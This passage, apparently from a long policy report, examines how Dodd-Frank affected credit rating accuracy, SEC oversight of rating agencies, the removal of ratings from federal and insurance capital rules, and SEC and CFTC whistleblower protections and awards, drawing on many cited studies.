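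If a bond has a 50 percent chance of a speculative grade, multiplying the odds by 1.19 raises that chance to about 54 percent. Price reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

The Fitch comparison matters most to the argument because lower ratings alone could mean that the law had corrected inflated ones. Ratings fell most where Fitch competed least and did not change significantly elsewhere. If the law had corrected inflated ratings, they should have fallen most where Fitch competed hardest, because earlier research suggested that ratings had been most inflated there. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were rating low to protect their reputations. They also found that the pattern grew stronger when they moved the assumed start of the law's effect from July 2009, when the first bill appeared, to December 2009 and then to July 2010.

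The result for false warnings is weaker than it sounds. Most speculative-grade bonds survive any given year, so nearly every speculative grade counts as a false warning, and the test largely repeats the finding that ratings fell. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment grade, so the study could not test whether the law reduced missed defaults, the errors that Congress cared about most. Without the adjustments, false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent of ratings after the law because companies' finances had improved. The conclusion therefore depends on how well the statistical model allows for the recovery.

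The study also leaves out mortgage securities, whose ratings had prompted the law. Much of that market had collapsed, and the government supported what remained, so comparing the periods before and after 2010 would show little about the law's effects.

Later research suggests that cautious ratings may affect companies' behavior. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the law than similar unrated companies. They attribute this to fear of a further downgrade, which unrated companies do not face.

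### Evidence that ratings improved

A broader set of tests suggests the opposite. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, compared ratings of nonfinancial companies before the crisis (2004 to June 2007), during it, and afterward (July 2009 to 2013). The main tests used all outstanding ratings as well as new announcements, because an agency that leaves a doubtful rating unchanged has in effect reaffirmed it.

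Agencies say their first aim is to rank borrowers so that those with the lowest ratings default most often. By this test, ratings improved both during and after the crisis. Agencies also missed fewer defaults. Before the crisis, 27 percent of the ratings on bonds that defaulted had been investment grade a year earlier, compared with none during or after it. False warnings became less common after the crisis, and agencies made fewer large, sudden downgrades.

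Like Dimitrov and colleagues, deHaan found that ratings were mostly lower for companies of similar strength. Lower ratings are compatible with better rankings, because lowering every grade by one notch leaves the order unchanged. The two studies conflict on false warnings, and the choice of sample can't fully explain this, because deHaan found a decline in false warnings among new announcements too.

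deHaan argues that investors paid less attention to downgrades because the mortgage failures had damaged trust in everything the agencies published. After the crisis, interest rates on companies' loans depended less on the borrowers' ratings, and fewer loan contracts tied the rate to a rating. Lenders' reliance on ratings fell less for Fitch than for Moody's and S&P, which had attracted more of the blame. In later years, lenders began to use ratings more again, as one would expect if trust was slowly returning.

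After the law, investors reacted less to downgrades but not to upgrades. This difference fits excessive caution by the agencies, and lost trust doesn't obviously explain it. However, upgrades hardly moved prices even before the law, so the reaction to them couldn't have fallen much.

On balance, deHaan's tests are the better measure of accuracy because they compare ratings with defaults in several ways. Their results make it unlikely that Dodd-Frank seriously damaged corporate ratings. But much of the improvement in ratings came before the law passed, so the tests do not show that the law improved them.

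### Separating the law from the crisis

Agencies had become stricter once before without any new liability, after they failed to warn about Enron and WorldCom. Studies by Alp and by Cheng and Neamtiu found that corporate ratings became tougher, timelier and more accurate from 2002. When Dimitrov and colleagues repeated their tests around the 2001 recession, they also found that ratings fell and false warnings rose. They argue that 2010 was different because the change was then concentrated where Fitch had a small market share, which was not the case around 2001.

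The result therefore depends mostly on the Fitch comparison, but Fitch's share may reflect other differences between industries, as Bae, Kang and Wang argued. In 2006 Fitch's share was lowest among makers of consumer durables and highest among utilities, and these industries may have recovered from the recession differently.

Other pressures on the agencies overlapped with Dodd-Frank. The SEC had already tightened its rules in 2008 and 2009, and investors were suing over mortgage ratings. The law also required regulators to stop relying on ratings, which could have reduced investors' interest in ratings for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after the law, companies on the border of investment grade were less likely to seek a third rating, and a third rating had much less effect on their borrowing costs.

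A cleaner test would need similar agencies outside the law, but it covered all the major American ones at once.

### What examinations and fines measure

The SEC's yearly examinations check whether a rating agency followed the law and its own procedures. Examiners do not assess whether a rating or a model is any good, because the SEC may not regulate the substance of ratings, as the SEC (2025) states in its report on the 2024 examinations. An agency with a poor method can pass by applying it consistently, so the examinations do not directly measure whether ratings improved.

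In 2013 examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods, and that all the large agencies had kept inadequate records, according to Carrier Management (2013). Five years later they reported better procedures but still found agencies departing from their own criteria, as ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) described. In 2024 they found faults at eight of the ten registered agencies. They classed three of the findings as material, a category that includes faults that could undermine a rating's quality or the agency's objectivity:

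- An analyst at a large agency voted on the rating of a company whose securities the analyst owned. The agency reported this itself and dismissed the analyst.
- A medium-sized agency left out a method that it should have used to rate one borrower, and did not notice for about five years, although several committees reviewed the rating.
- A senior employee involved in sales at a small agency told an analyst that numerous ratings needed action, and a committee met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

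Faults like these can produce bad ratings, so compliance has some bearing on quality. In 2023, examiners had also criticized a small agency for a performance system that they thought encouraged analysts to work as fast as possible regardless of quality, and the agency dropped it. But the number of findings can't show whether ratings are improving, because examiners choose files by risk and change their focus from year to year. Thomas Butler, then head of the Office of Credit Ratings, said its oversight "is improving compliance", according to Private Banker International, which is a narrower claim than saying ratings had become more accurate.

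The published rating histories are more useful for judging accuracy, since anyone can compare them with defaults. But in 2024, examiners found that one large agency had omitted a significant number of ratings from its history for several years. That omission could matter more than many of the other faults to someone testing the agency's record, because the missing ratings might include the worst ones.

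Fines, too, have mostly punished misconduct related to ratings rather than inaccurate ratings. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* lists the orders against each agency. In January 2015, S&P agreed to pay the SEC more than $58 million, largely over misleading statements about how it rated commercial mortgage securities. In September 2024, the SEC fined six agencies a total of about $49 million for failing to keep employees' work messages. S&P agreed to pay a much larger sum, $1.4 billion, to the Justice Department and state authorities in 2015 over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. That case concerned ratings from before Dodd-Frank, so the largest penalty for bad ratings did not depend on the new law.

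The SEC can also limit what an agency may rate. In 2013 it revoked Egan-Jones's registration for asset-backed and government securities after finding that the firm had misstated its experience. When the firm applied to register again, the SEC (2026) cited past examinations of the firm and questioned whether it had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". The SEC refused the application in August. Examination findings can therefore count against an agency's application, even though examiners do not judge the ratings themselves.

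In March 2026 the SEC also refused to exempt Egan-Jones from a rule that bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10 percent or more of its yearly revenue. The dispute began when a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). The rule gives legal force to the old idea that a gatekeeper should not depend on any one client. It is harder for small agencies to follow because one large order can put them over the limit.

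The SEC warns that registering a rating agency is not a "seal of approval" and that users must judge ratings for themselves. But state insurance regulators had accepted ratings from any registered agency when setting insurers' capital requirements, without testing the agency in any other way. In November 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) acknowledged that this could amount to "blind reliance".

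## Removing ratings from financial regulation

Like state insurance regulators, other American regulators relied on credit ratings. From the 1970s, they wrote ratings into hundreds of rules on banks, brokers, pensions and investment funds, often to decide what an institution could buy or how much capital it needed. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules.

### When a rating becomes a permit

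The law professor Frank Partnoy had proposed this more than a decade earlier. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), he tried to explain why rating agencies were thriving although, in his view, their ratings gave investors less and less information. He argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licenses" instead of information. When a rule grants benefits for a high rating, the rating works as a permit to enjoy those benefits.

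Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million, and the law bars banks from buying bonds below investment grade. With an investment-grade rating, the company can borrow at 6 percent a year. Without one it must pay 7 percent, because banks can't bid. The rating is worth $1 million a year to the company even if every investor ignores the agency's opinion.

Such a rule also gives the agency less reason to protect its reputation. Partnoy imagines a government that lets people buy only Grade A meat and approves a few private companies to grade it. A grader could then give a Grade A to meat full of fat and filler, and customers would still need its seal. The grader would mainly have to keep the government's approval.

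In 1936, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, issued an early rule of this kind. It barred the banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to published rating manuals for the meaning of "speculative." More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. The rule did not name particular agencies, so it gave none an advantage over the others. The SEC went further in 1975, when it tied brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a few agencies it recognized. New agencies then found it very hard to compete.

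Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2018), in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with the same rating were more likely to default if they had received it after the SEC's action in 1975. Companies first rated Baa, the lowest investment grade on Moody's scale, were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade later if they were rated after the action rather than before it. An earlier draft, *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (2014), found a stronger effect on defaults among smaller companies.

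The result fits Partnoy's argument, but the timing makes the cause uncertain. Moody's and S&P had begun charging issuers only a few years earlier, and that change alone could have inflated ratings. The SEC's action also made ratings more useful and shut out competitors at the same time, so those two effects are hard to separate.

Partnoy also goes too far if he means that ratings carry no information. He himself cites a study of bonds from 1900 to 1943 in which 10 percent of those with Moody's top rating defaulted, compared with more than 40 percent of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. His better point is that agencies often downgrade a borrower after investors know it is in trouble.

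He wanted regulators to use credit spreads instead of ratings. A bond's credit spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond, and it changes as soon as investors change their minds. But investors can be as wrong as agencies. Before 2007 they treated AAA mortgage securities as almost free of risk, so a rule based on spreads would have let banks buy them too. In a panic, such a rule could also force institutions to sell while prices were falling.

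### What replaced ratings in federal rules

Section 939A of Dodd-Frank gave each federal agency a year to find the rules that mentioned credit ratings. The agency then had to replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate, as *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* explains. The Federal Reserve found 46 references in its rules, according to CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*.

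The agencies chose quite different substitutes:

| Rule | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds a bank may buy | Investment-grade rating | The bank judges that the risk of default is low and that the borrower can pay for the life of the bond |
| Securities a money-market fund may hold | Top short-term rating for 97 percent of the fund | The fund's board judges that each security carries "minimal credit risks" |
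| Bank capital for layered securities | The security's rating | A formula based on the underlying loans and the layer's place in the order of losses |
| Companies that may use a short form to register new debt | Investment-grade rating | Size and experience, such as $1 billion of debt sold in registered offerings over three years |

The first two replacements move the judgment from the agency to the buyer. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, considers the bank rule the best example of a successful change. A bank may still look at ratings and buy outside analysis, but it must consider other evidence, keep a record of it and make the final decision itself. The board of a money-market fund must examine the issuer's finances, sources of cash, ability to repay in a crisis and competitive position.

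These tests are harder to enforce than the old ones. An examiner could look up a rating in seconds, but now has to argue with a fund's board about whether a risk is "minimal". The board also has a reason to judge risks leniently, because riskier securities pay more interest and higher returns attract customers.

The registration test avoids this problem because anyone can add up a company's past debt sales. But it measures how well investors know a company rather than how likely the company is to repay. That may be enough for a rule about paperwork, though it would be a poor way to set a bank's capital requirements.

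Some changes took a long time. In 2014, the SEC published a rule removing ratings from its regulations on brokers' finances, where the 1975 system had begun. It did not finish removing them from Regulation M, which restricts trading by those selling a new security, until June 2023. SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) said the replacement, based on credit risk models, was designed to be hard to evade or manipulate.

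### The contrast with Basel

Bank regulators from the major economies agree on common capital standards through the Basel Committee. Because those standards still use ratings, Section 939A made it harder for the United States to adopt them. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reported that the section delayed the new capital requirements that the committee had approved in 2009 for securitized assets.

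The two approaches can require very different amounts of capital for the same corporate loan. In countries that use ratings, the standard Basel method counts a loan to a company rated AA- or higher at 20 percent of its value. With a basic capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank needs $1.60 of capital for every $100 it lends. The standard American method counts nearly all corporate loans at full value, so the bank needs $8 whether the borrower is very safe or quite risky. Rating agencies can't lower that figure by inflating a rating, but a bank also saves no capital by lending to the safer borrower, and the riskier one usually pays more interest.

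Ratings also remained in American law. Partnoy's 2017 article lists federal statutes that still required investment-grade ratings for loans to highway and water projects. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a cutoff at BBB-. Section 939A does not bind the states, which regulate insurance.

### The insurers' switch to modeled losses

State insurance regulators did replace ratings for one kind of investment, and researchers have studied the results closely. Before the change, a life insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.4 percent of a bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts) if the bond was in the safest class, 10 percent if it was rated B and 30 percent if it was in the riskiest class.

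After the agencies downgraded huge numbers of mortgage securities, this system would have quadrupled the capital insurers needed to hold against them in 2009. The regulators' national association, the NAIC, stopped using ratings for securities backed by home loans at the end of that year, and for those backed by commercial property a year later. Instead, it bought estimates of expected losses from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock.

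This also removed the issuer's power to choose and pay the one who judged the security. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, looked for signs that the two firms' own investments had influenced their estimates and found nothing unusual. The trouble came from how the NAIC turned the estimates into capital requirements:

1. The NAIC takes the expected loss on a security and subtracts any discount from face value in the insurer's accounts. If the model expects a loss of 12 percent of face value and the insurer values the security at 90 percent, the insurer needs capital of about 2 percent of face value.
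2. Risky securities sell at a discount because buyers expect losses. An insurer that buys one at the market price, or has already written it down to that price, may have a discount as large as the expected loss. It then needs almost no capital.
3. The model tends to set the expected loss too low. It ignores lost interest payments and does not allow for the fact that losses tend to come in bad times. On average, it implied that securities were worth 86 percent of face value, while the market priced them at 81 percent.
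4. An insurer can therefore look for securities that pay high interest because they could do very badly in a recession. As long as the discount covers the average loss, the worst case does not affect the capital requirement.

Suppose a life insurer pays $75 for a B-rated security with a face value of $100, and the model's estimate of the expected loss is $20. The $25 discount more than covers that loss, so the insurer needs only the minimum capital of 0.4 percent, or 30 cents, instead of the $7.50 required under the old system. If a recession cuts the security's value to $50, the insurer loses $25 and has 30 cents of capital set aside for it.

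Subtracting the discount is reasonable because an insurer that has written a security down from $100 to $75 has already taken a $25 loss and should not have to set aside capital for the same loss. But capital is supposed to cover losses beyond the expected ones, and the new formula required almost no capital for those.

### What the insurers did

Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities in 2012, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. Hanley and Nikolova put the capital savings at $17.6 billion, according to Ellul's summary in *Paper Spotlight*.

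Insurers also kept more risk. Becker and colleagues found that the share of insurers' mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22 percent in 2009 to 34 percent in 2015. The share stayed at about 5 percent among their other bonds, which remained under the old system. The difference arose mainly because insurers became more willing to keep mortgage securities after a downgrade, while they went on selling other downgraded bonds.

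The comparison with other bonds makes it unlikely that insurers had simply become more willing to take risks. The formula allows a second test because the capital requirement rises in steps. At one step, a small difference in expected loss could raise a life insurer's requirement from 1.3 to 4.6 percent. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell a security whose expected loss was just above one of these steps than one just below it. Capital requirements therefore affected what they sold, and lower requirements probably led them to keep more securities.

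Insurers also bought riskier securities after the reform. Their share of new mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to their share of safer ones. Few new mortgage securities were issued in those years, so these purchases added only modestly to the industry's total risk. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, likewise found that insurers with greater capital savings were more likely to buy low-rated mortgage securities.

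The reform had a short-term benefit. Hanley and Nikolova found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities. Such sales could have pushed prices down further in a weak market. But as Becker and colleagues point out, the NAIC could have achieved the same benefit without lowering the requirements for new purchases. Large life insurers gained the most, which is consistent with lobbying but does not prove it.

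The NAIC dealt with the conflict of interest but ended up with a weaker safeguard. A regulator that replaces a flawed rating has to check what the new measure leaves out and whether the firms it regulates can profit from the omission.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

Ratings still help set insurers' capital requirements for most other bonds. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* describes research that found insurers' use of private ratings has increased tenfold since 2018. Privately rated debt makes up 12 percent of American life insurers' portfolios, and 36 percent at Everlake, which the investment firm Blackstone owns. The researchers estimate that insurers would need $4.5 billion more capital a year if private ratings were as strict as public ones. Some in the industry dispute this.

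Much of a private rating's value to an insurer comes from the lower capital requirement it allows, so private ratings are a nearly pure example of what Partnoy calls a regulatory license. The NAIC plans to check these ratings more closely.

In 2026, the dispute for banks is mainly about how much capital they need. *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (2026), a June speech reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, warned that the Federal Reserve's recent proposals and other changes, including lower capital requirements, considerably weaken bank regulation.

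### Investors who still want ratings

Section 939A does not cover private contracts such as investment mandates, which tell a fund's managers what they may buy and often set a minimum rating. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2022) uses text analysis to examine the mandates of American and European bond funds. By 2020, 94 percent of the American funds and 65 percent of the European ones used ratings in some way. In both places, the share that did not use them had fallen by almost half since 2010.

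If private investors valued ratings only for the regulatory permissions they conferred, they should have had little reason to use them more after Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Partnoy argues that decades of regulation taught institutions to depend on ratings out of habit. Habit could explain why funds kept using ratings, but it explains the increase less well. Baghai and colleagues point to a lack of practical alternatives and to the need to control fund managers. A pension fund can't review every trade its managers make, but it can easily check that their bonds have an average rating of at least A, as the California public employees' fund required in 2015.

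Fund mandates that limit holdings by credit rating preserve some of the agencies' power. If a downgrade to speculative grade forces many funds to stop buying a company's bonds, the company will pay to avoid it, whether the limit comes from a law or a contract. But a fund can change its mandate when an agency's ratings prove unreliable, without waiting for Congress or a regulator.

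## Paying and protecting insiders who report fraud

Auditors, inspectors and rating agencies mostly see what a company shows them, but an employee may have typed the false invoice or heard the finance chief ask for it. Sarbanes-Oxley tried to protect employees who report fraud, and Dodd-Frank began to pay them.

### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds came to light at American companies with at least $750 million in assets. All led to investor lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. To screen out weak suits, the researchers excluded those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who started the exposure. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee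 the press called the whistleblower.

Leaving out the frauds that companies' own directors and managers revealed, 152 cases remained:

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Securities analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Investors' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

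Auditors and the SEC, who have a legal duty to look for misreporting, together exposed fewer than one fraud in five. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raised journalists' share to 24 percent and lowered auditors' to 7 percent.

The table probably understates the role of employees, because a fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a reporter counts as the journalist's discovery. It may also understate the role of auditors, because the sample leaves out cases in which an auditor made a company correct its accounts before publication.

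Auditors had a reason to keep quiet about fraud. Half of those that exposed a fraud soon lost the client, compared with 14 to 15 percent of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Auditors' share of fraud discoveries rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard also gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed unnamed.

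Financial rewards seem to have overcome some of this reluctance. The False Claims Act, a much older law, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. These suits are most common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for differences between industries. Employees in their sample who won these suits collected $46.7 million on average.

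The health care comparison is suggestive, but it measures the share of known frauds that employees exposed, not the total number exposed. If a reward only leads an employee to report a fraud a month before a journalist would have, the employees' share rises, but investors learn of the fraud only a month sooner.

### Protection against retaliation

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids public companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. Employees who win can get their jobs back, with lost pay. Section 301 also requires audit committees to set up procedures that let employees complain confidentially and anonymously, without going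 through the managers they accuse.

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees who complained of retaliation won only 3.6 percent of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that went on to the department's judges. Many lost on legal points, such as missing the deadline for complaints, which was then 90 days. Some strong cases may have settled, and some weak ones deserved to lose, but odds this low would do little to reassure an employee afraid of being fired for reporting fraud.

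Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new protection under Section 806 led employees to expose more frauds. Their data end in 2004, so this was an early test on few cases. But the result makes sense, because even an employee who wins only gets back what the employer took, and may find it hard to get hired elsewhere.

Internal hotlines have a better record. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied more than a million employee reports to company hotlines. Companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. A high number of complaints may therefore be a sign that employees trust the hotline rather than a sign of more misconduct. But well-run companies probably have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, so the hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

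Two Supreme Court decisions have since changed what employees can expect. Trevor Murray analyzed commercial mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his published views were his own. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS dismissed him soon afterward, in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required him to prove that UBS meant to retaliate.

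In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees, who can rarely prove a manager's motives. But in 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again, over a different flaw in the jury instructions. It ordered a new trial 13 years after he lost his job.

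Dodd-Frank offers stronger protection than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay, more time to sue and direct access to the courts. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, because the law defines a whistleblower that way. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected violations to senior managers. He had not told the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

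The decision gives a nervous employee a reason to contact the SEC before speaking to a manager, even if the manager would have fixed the problem. The SEC received a record number of tips in the year of the decision, and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) attributed the increase partly to the ruling.

### How the SEC pays for a tip

The 10 to 30 percent that Section 922 of Dodd-Frank promises is the total for all the whistleblowers in a case, who must share it. The process takes five steps:

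1. The whistleblower files a tip with the SEC, online or by mail. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer.
2. SEC staff decide whether to pursue it. An investigation can last years, and the whistleblower may hear little about it.
3. If the SEC wins sanctions above $1 million, it posts a notice of the case. Whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply for an award.
4. Staff issue a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest. The commissioners make the final one.
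5. The SEC pays the award from a fund that it fills with money from violators, so the award does not reduce what harmed investors receive.

The SEC refuses an award if the applicant came forward only after investigators had asked about the matter, if the information was not original, or if staff never used it. An auditor who learns of a client's fraud through the yearly audit generally can't collect an award either, with some exceptions. The SEC did not want to pay auditors extra for reporting what they already had a duty to report, but the exclusion means that auditors who report fraud risk losing the client and get no reward.

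Suppose an accountant at a machine maker reports that the company records sales before it ships the machines. The SEC imposes a penalty of $8 million and orders the company to give up $4 million of profit, but the company can pay only $9 million of the $12 million. The award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, or $900,000 to $2.7 million. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an award should be the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million and the whistleblower did nothing wrong, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The accountant should therefore receive $2.7 million.

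If the accountant had waited two years without a good reason, the presumption would not have applied, and the SEC might have paid 20 percent, or $1.8 million. If the sanctions had totaled $1 million or less, the accountant would have received nothing. The accountant would also have received nothing if the company had gone bankrupt without paying, because an award is a percentage of the money collected. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award to someone who had identified witnesses and helped draft subpoenas, but the agency had collected no money to pay the award.

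Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC decides whether to act on a tip, and the whistleblower receives no award unless the agency brings a case. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, a whistleblower can pursue a case alone if the government declines it. A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to that arrangement in September 2026, according to Phillips & Cohen (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

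### Whether rewards deter fraud

A manager who knows that any of 20 subordinates could earn millions by reporting a fraud may decide not to commit it. Berger and Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Dodd-Frank covered all public companies at once, so they needed a comparison group that the law affected less. Some states already had false claims laws that let whistleblowers seek a reward if a company's fraud had cost a state pension fund money. Companies whose shares those funds owned were therefore already exposed to paid whistleblowers, and served as the comparison group.

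Berger and Lee found that Dodd-Frank reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at newly exposed companies by 12 to 22 percent relative to the comparison group. If about one in ten large companies commits fraud, as the estimate that allows for undetected cases implies, that would mean one or two fewer fraudulent companies per hundred. This is a large effect for a program that costs law-abiding companies very little. However, pension funds do not choose their shares at random, so the two groups may have recovered from the financial crisis differently. In *The Deterrent Effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program on Financial Reporting Securities Violations*, Wiedman and Zhu also conclude that the program discouraged misreporting, so the result is less likely to depend on one comparison group.

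Whistleblowers also seem to help once a case is under way. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin and colleagues matched employees' allegations in government records with federal enforcement actions over false financial reporting. Cases with a whistleblower began sooner. On average, company penalties were about $93 million higher and executives' prison sentences about 27 months longer. Inside evidence can strengthen a case, but employees may also be more willing to report the most blatant frauds, which would draw heavy penalties anyway. Most of these cases also predate the SEC's awards, so the study is stronger evidence that whistleblowers help than that paying them does.

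*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the effect of paying whistleblowers by comparing suits under the False Claims Act where their financial incentives were stronger with those where they were weaker. Stronger incentives led whistleblowers to file more suits, and the government investigated the suits for longer, joined a larger share of them and settled a larger share.

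### Weak tips, hotlines and lawyers

The False Claims Act results count against the criticism that rewards attract people with thin evidence who hope to get rich, because a flood of poor suits should have lowered the share that the government chose to join. An earlier draft of the fraud detection study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), likewise found that rewards helped detection "without increasing frivolous suits". But these results may not apply to SEC tips, which are free to send, whereas the time and legal fees of a lawsuit deter some people with weak claims.

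The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent about 14,000 the year before. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, two individuals also sent about 7,000 in fiscal 2023, while everyone else sent about 11,000 in both fiscal 2023 and 2024. Growth in the total is therefore a poor measure of how many people have something useful to report. Tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000 in fiscal 2025.

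The SEC can easily set aside a mass of tips from two senders. The time staff spend on ordinary tips that lead nowhere is probably a more serious problem. By the senders' own description, only 11 percent of the tips in 2025 concerned corporate disclosures and accounts, while more than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent offerings. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly claim awards without any basis, and it banned five that year, but this power doesn't cover useless tips.

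Companies worried from the start that rewards would lead employees to skip the internal hotline and go straight to the SEC, turning small problems into federal cases. They asked the SEC to make internal reporting a condition of an award. The SEC declined because employees whose managers were committing the fraud would have had to warn them. Instead, it may increase an award if the whistleblower reported internally. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as if it had received it on the earlier date.

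In several annual reports, the SEC has said roughly three-quarters or more of the insiders who won awards had first raised the problem internally or knew their superiors were aware of it. These figures cover only successful whistleblowers, who may be more careful than most, but they suggest that many employees turn to the SEC after their company has failed to act. *Digital Realty* works against the SEC's policy of rewarding internal reporting, because an employee who reports only internally can gain a larger award later but lacks Dodd-Frank's protection until they report to the SEC.

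A percentage award can also tempt an employee to let a fraud grow. A whistleblower gets nothing if the sanctions are $900,000, but up to $900,000 if they reach $3 million. The SEC can cut an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. It cut another four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The risk that someone else will report first may hurry employees more than the threat of a smaller percentage.

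In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022), the law professor Alexander Platt used records he obtained from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. He found that a small group of lawyers who handle many whistleblower cases, some of them former officials, represented a large share of the people who won awards. These lawyers may have better access to the agencies' staff. They also have good reason to reject weak cases, because they are usually paid only from an award, so the SEC's staff may sensibly read their tips first. The award records don't show whether access or screening matters more. Outsiders also can't check whether the SEC treats similar tips alike, because it hides the names of whistleblowers and companies to prevent retaliation.

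Delay may weaken the incentive to report more than anything else, because an employee who loses a salary today has to weigh that against an uncertain payment several years away. The CFTC takes more than two years on average to decide on an award, according to RegAlert's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), and the investigation takes additional time. Payment can come even later. The SEC paid about $170 million in fiscal 2025, and Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency had awarded $110.3 million of this in earlier years.

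The 30 percent presumption is meant to speed up smaller cases by sparing staff arguments over whether a tip deserves 22 percent or 25. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed the same presumption for awards of up to $5 million, and it has since approved the final rule, according to Newsroom America. The presumption costs the agencies little because violators provide the money.

### Awards in 2025 and 2026

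The SEC's awards fell sharply in fiscal 2025 and partly recovered in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. The figures below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024):

| Fiscal year | Awards | People paid or due payment | Average award | Enforcement actions | Money ordered from violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
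| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 | $2.7 billion, as adjusted by the SEC |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 | $1.1 billion |

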